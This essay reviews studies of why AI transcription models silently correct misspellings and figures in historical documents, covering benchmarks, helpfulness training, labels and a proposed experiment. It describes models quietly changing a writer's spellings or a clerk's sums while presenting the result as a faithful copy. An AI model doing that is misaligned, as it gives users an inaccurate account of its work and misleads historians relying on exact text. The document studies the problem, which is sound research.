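In *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, Humphries compared transcripts from three models, and the comparison missed some corrections. The Gemini 3 Pro transcript had 139 errors, not counting capitals and punctuation. Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4.7 differed from it in 374 places, about 4% of the text, and these included 106 of the errors. Neither model differed from it on the other 33.

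Of the 33 errors that all three models shared, about 11 were spelling corrections such as "Moose" for "Mooss". Another third involved page numbers and damaged words, where the models often differed from the reference only in how they marked a gap. The rest included three wrong dates or numbers, two insertions and five deletions.

The 11 corrected words in 50 pages are those that remained despite a prompt to retain spelling errors and a check by two other models. Few readers would mind one every four or five pages, but Humphries doesn't say how many of the 106 errors that the comparison caught were also spelling corrections, so 11 is a minimum for Gemini 3 Pro.

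He thinks the shared corrections involve spellings that are extremely unlikely given what the models learned in training, which fits the account based on Bayes' rule. It also means the method works least well on a writer's rarest spellings, which are often the ones a historian of language most wants to see.

Asking a second model to correct the first one's transcript no longer helps much either. Humphries found that this worked with older models, whose transcripts had many obvious errors, but that recent models introduce about as many errors as they fix. Levchenko had similar results on Russian print. A model given both the transcript and the image did no better than it did with the image alone, and it made the text worse when given only the transcript.

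### The newest models

No published test appears to count spelling corrections by the strongest models of late 2026, such as Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some related models have been tested for overall accuracy. In RISE's *medieval manuscripts* benchmark, which uses a fifteenth-century German manuscript from Basel, the median character error rate across 118 tests was 29.6% on November 20, 2026. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon shared the best result, 8.8%, or about one wrong character in eleven. Misreading is therefore still a serious problem in difficult handwriting, and spelling corrections would be hard to pick out among the other errors.

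Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 score exactly the same as Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 on RISE's old German newspaper advertisements. All four may be making the same few changes, possibly including corrected spellings, or they may all differ from the reference on some point of layout. Someone would have to compare the transcripts with the images to find out. If the shared changes are corrections, switching between these models wouldn't remove them.

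More capable models can also check transcripts in a new way, by testing whether the figures agree. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, describes giving GPT-6.2 Astra an 8,002-row transcript of a merchant's daybook and 353 images of its pages. Over a few hours, the model used the prices, quantities and totals to find and fix errors in the transcript, more thoroughly than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5 had. This is a good way to catch misread digits, but a total that doesn't fit may instead be the clerk's own mistake. The model will silently correct his arithmetic unless it goes back to the image each time and keeps his figure where it is legible.

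## Whether training models to be helpful causes it

Some readers of a merchant's accounts would be glad to have the clerk's sums put right. Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give people what they want, so silent correction could be a side effect of that training. The argument has four steps:

1. Most people who ask a chatbot to transcribe a page want text they can read, quote or search, and don't care about keeping the typos.
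2. During training, people compare the model's answers, and these raters prefer the cleaner transcript.
3. The model learns to tidy the text whenever someone asks for a transcription.
4. The habit persists even when someone asks for an exact copy.

Training models to be helpful could reward silent correction even if raters don't care whether the text is clean. A rater who doesn't check every word against the image will take a correctly copied "brohter" for the model's mistake, and may rate a transcript with "brother" higher. This is plausible, but none of the studies discussed here measured how raters judge transcripts.

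Such training would add to the effect of the language prior. In its standard form, the developer rewards the answers that raters prefer and penalizes the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. At the best balance between the two, the odds of writing A instead of B become:

new odds = old odds × exp[(reward for A − reward for B) / β]

Here β is the strength of the penalty. On a very sharp scan of the misspelling "recieved", the image favours the misspelling by 10,000 to 1 and the prior favours "received" by 500 to 1. The model therefore starts with odds of 20 to 1 for copying the mistake, and the raters' preference would have to multiply the odds of "received" by more than 20 to reverse that. On the poorer image, where the evidence for "recieved" was only 20 to 1, the model wrote "received" without any influence from raters.

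The third and fourth steps also lead to different predictions. If a model tidies text because it infers that the reader wants this, it should stop when told to copy every mistake. In FaithC4, such an instruction removed 30–48% of the extra errors, which gives this idea some support, although that figure includes errors of every kind. A habit that persists despite the instruction is harder to identify, because the output looks the same as when a language prior outweighs the image.

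### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says models should consider "not just the literal wording of instructions, but also the underlying intent". Taken alone, this could justify tidying the spelling in a letter for someone who only wants to read it. But the same section says models should "never overstep" by pursuing goals that the instructions neither state nor imply. If the user's intent is unclear, the model can make a safe guess and state its assumptions.

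Under these rules, a model asked simply to "transcribe this letter" could reasonably modernize the spelling, but only if it said that it had. If the user asks it to keep every mistake, the wording and the intent agree, and the model should copy the text as written.

OpenAI revised the document in August 2026. The main changes listed in *Model Release Notes* (2026) include a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, but nothing about literal wording and intent. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that it expects models to fill in missing details, especially when they work on their own. A model that digitizes a folder of letters unsupervised would have to decide for itself how to treat spelling.

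Such documents can influence training directly. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, plays "a crucial role" in training Claude. But a model also learns from the answers it is rewarded for, so if raters rewarded tidy transcripts, it could have learned to correct spelling silently regardless of the guidance.

### Training text and training labels

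Word frequencies are a simpler explanation, because a model gets its language prior from them before any rater is involved. The prior can change words even when there is no image to misread. In *Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022), researchers had a GPT model explain which words had influenced another program's decisions about a text. When it repeated words from the text, it sometimes fixed capitals and small typos. In one film review it even changed "good premise" to "bad premise". The model was following instructions, so these examples can't separate word frequency from helpfulness, but they show that silent correction also happens without images.

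Another possible cause is the labels, the reference transcripts a model learns from. If the people who made them normalized the spelling or expanded abbreviations, the model will learn to do the same. The labels may also come from another model, in which case they include any corrections it made.

According to *olmOCR* (2025), the developers of olmOCR, for example, gave GPT-4o images of PDF pages and trained a smaller vision-language model on its transcripts. In October 2024, they had compared several models for the job by looking at how well each put the text of a few moderately complicated pages into reading order. That comparison tested layout and might not have revealed a corrected typo.

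The developers gave GPT-4o the image along with any text that software could extract from the PDF, and the position of that text. For a PDF made on a computer, the extracted text normally has the original typos. A scan of an old letter usually has no stored text, or only the output of earlier OCR software, so GPT-4o could have passed on its own corrections in the labels. Nobody appears to have counted how many labels contain one. FaithC4 tested a later version, olmOCR-2-7B, whose labels may differ.

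Even perfectly accurate labels may not teach a model to copy mistakes. Most modern documents contain few typos, so the word on the page is nearly always the likely one. For those words, a model that relies on its language prior gets the same reward as one that reads each letter. To learn to copy mistakes, the model needs training pages where the likely word differs from what is written.

### Models that aren't assistants

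The five OCR-specialized models in FaithC4, including olmOCR-2, rewrote words too. One of them, LightOnOCR-2-1B, receives only the page image, so it can't infer what a reader wants from a request. So a model can correct text silently without acting as an assistant.

This doesn't rule out helpfulness training as a cause. GPT-4o, which wrote the original olmOCR labels, is an assistant, and a model trained on its transcripts could learn any tendency it has to correct or normalize text. The smaller model might also have had some assistant training before its developers adapted it for OCR.

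Gemini 3 Flash is a general assistant, yet it restored none of the scrambled words, so training a model to be helpful evidently doesn't always cause silent correction. It could still contribute in other models, since developers reward different things and scrambled words may look less like mistakes to fix than ordinary typos do.

### Correcting mistakes on request

If silent correction were a helpful skill used at the wrong moment, models should be good at correcting text when asked. ReViCo tests this with photographs of signs, menus and labels in Chinese and English. The model has to list each wrong word with its correction, or report that there are none.

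In the first version, Liang and Zhang found that GPT-4o did best but fixed only 30% of the mistakes. On a sample of 50 photographs with mistakes, two people fully corrected 41 and GPT-4o corrected 16. *ReViCo* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,229 photographs. The table gives some of its results. F1 combines the other two columns into a score out of 100.

| Model | Mistakes fixed | Proposed corrections that were right | F1 |
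|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 6.2% | 5.0% | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16.5% | 34.9% | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.6% | 48.2% | 38.2 |
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 59.0% | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 81.0% | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% | 81.4% | 80.1 |
| Seed-2.0 | 83.0% | 84.4% | 83.7 |

The best models are now good at this task. In a new sample of 100 photographs with mistakes, people fully corrected 82 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 57. Gemini 3.1 Pro and ByteDance's Seed-2.0 were not in that comparison, but they fully corrected 72% and 71% of the photographs with mistakes in the whole collection.

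ReViCo also tests mistakes that are harder to correct than "brohter". For the 2026 version, annotators had to choose mistakes that a reader could resolve only from the surroundings, such as "tongues" instead of "tongs" on a bakery sign. A model with a low score may still be able to fix ordinary typos.

Still, the results fit poorly with the idea of a misplaced skill. InternVL3.5-4B restored the most scrambled words in FaithC4 but can barely correct mistakes on request. Qwen3-VL-4B restored fewer and is better at correcting on request. Two small models can't establish a pattern, but there is a good reason to expect one. A model has to detect a mistake to correct it on request, but a model that reads "prbolem" as "problem" may never have detected the mistake, so some silent corrections may be closer to oversights than to deliberate edits.

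Small models also correct things that aren't wrong. About half of the photographs in which Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported a mistake had none. Larger models tend to miss mistakes instead. Qwen3-VL-32B was right 97% of the time when it reported a mistake, but it found nothing wrong in more than half of the photographs that had one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested reading and correcting separately. They gave transcripts of the photographs to Qwen3-235B, a language model that had no access to the images, and asked it to find the mistakes. Some of the transcripts came from people and others from software.

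| Source of the transcripts | Photographs with mistakes that the model flagged | Flagged photographs that had mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 58.6% | 77.4% |
| GLM-OCR (specialized) | 58.6% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (general) | 47.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (general) | 43.5% | 77.3% |
| HunyuanOCR (specialized) | 15.1% | 82.9% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to imperfect recognition. But ordinary misreadings should add mistakes to the transcripts and lead to more false alarms, as may have happened with GLM-OCR. With HunyuanOCR's transcripts, the language model found far fewer mistakes and raised fewer false alarms. Silent correction would produce this result by removing mistakes before the language model saw the text. Omitted text could also explain it, and comparing HunyuanOCR's transcripts with the photographs would show which happened. If HunyuanOCR did silently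 correct the text, then the system that did so most in this test was a specialized OCR system rather than one of the two general models.

### Before and after instruction tuning

The most direct evidence would come from testing one model before and after instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches it to follow requests and give answers people rate as helpful. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for copying misspelled text, though several studies come close.

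*ParaPO* (2025) measured how often models reproduce passages memorized from their training data. The table shows scores for the base model Llama 3.1 8B, which has no instruction tuning, and for two stages of Tulu, a tuned version of it. Higher scores mean more verbatim copying.

| Stage | Web text | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.4 | 16.0 |
| After learning from example answers | 22.1 | 1.8 |
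| After preference training and reinforcement learning | 19.9 | 1.2 |

Instruction tuning clearly made verbatim reproduction of memorized text less common. Most of the drop came from training on example answers, before any training on preferences. If copying from a page followed the same pattern, the people or models that wrote the examples would matter more than the raters in the second step of the argument. But reciting a memorized book is very different from copying a visible page, and a model could easily get worse at one without getting worse at the other.

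Instruction tuning can also narrow a model's style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that a base version of Llama 3.1 best matched the range of styles in human writing. An older base model, davinci-002, also did well, although the researchers note that it was the last model in the study trained without text from earlier language models. A preference for standard prose might extend to spelling, but the study didn't test copying.

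*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compared base and tuned models on questions containing typos. Tuning raised scores overall but didn't make the models cope better with typos. On a set of mathematics problems, the scores of tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 when the typo rate reached 40%. Tuning could still make models more inclined to write the standard form of a misspelled word they recognize.

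In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues (2025) make the most specific argument that instruction tuning is to blame. Based on their experience preparing training data, they argue that the people who write example answers aim for correct, readable text, so models seldom see a request for deliberate typos. They call the models' resulting difficulty in writing any other way "cognitive inertia".

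The test used requests such as answering in three sentences that contain one, two and three typos respectively. In English, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B succeeded 14% of the time, the variant that reasons before answering 47%, and OpenAI's o3 88%. All three models had further training after the base stage, so the results can't show what that training did. The task also involves inventing and counting typos, which is harder than copying one from a page. But o3's score shows that a model can still produce misspellings on request after such training.

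### Training that rewards exact copying

Whatever the cause, developers could train models to copy more faithfully. Lee and colleagues say they didn't test this. Ordinary training on faithful transcriptions helps but may not be enough, since Qwen still modernized some words after the Helsinki researchers trained it on old spelling.

Zhang and colleagues tried the reverse and used reinforcement learning to reward correction. They used software to insert mistakes into photographs, which gave them 4,531 training examples. A model earned half a point for finding each mistake and another half for fixing it. It lost a tenth of a point for every correction beyond the true number of mistakes. On a photograph without mistakes, it earned a full point for reporting none.

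The training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's F1 from 37.1 to 68.7 for recognizing which photographs had mistakes, but only from 14.7 to 18.6 for correcting them. Qwen3-VL-8B's F1 for correction stayed at about 19. Apparently, rewards can improve a model's corrections more slowly than they change how readily it reports mistakes.

A developer could use the same method to reward copying, and scoring would be easier. If software inserts the mistakes, the developer knows exactly which letters the transcript should contain. The character error rate alone would be a poor reward because one corrected typo barely changes it. The altered words would need extra weight. The training set would also need pages without mistakes, or the model might learn to put errors into correctly spelled words.

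### An experiment that would separate the causes

A researcher could ask each of the three stages of Llama and Tulu in the ParaPO comparison to copy the same passages, which would contain planted typos. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so all three would need a few examples of exact copying in the prompt. The researcher would then count how many of the typos each one corrected, with and without an instruction to keep mistakes.

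To include reading, the researcher could connect each version to the same image encoder, the part of a model that processes pictures, and train all three on the same pages with exact labels. Repeating that training with labels written by GPT-4o would test the effect of the labels. The explanations predict different results:

| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Word frequencies | All three versions restore words at similar rates |
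| Tidy example answers | The rate rises after the model learns from examples |
| Raters' preferences | The rate rises again after preference training |
| Tidied OCR labels | The rate is higher with GPT-4o's labels than with exact ones |

More than one of these could be true. The last stage of Tulu also includes reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a rise there would need a further test to show that preferences caused it. The text-only part requires no new training, and a model with 8 billion parameters can run on a single graphics card.
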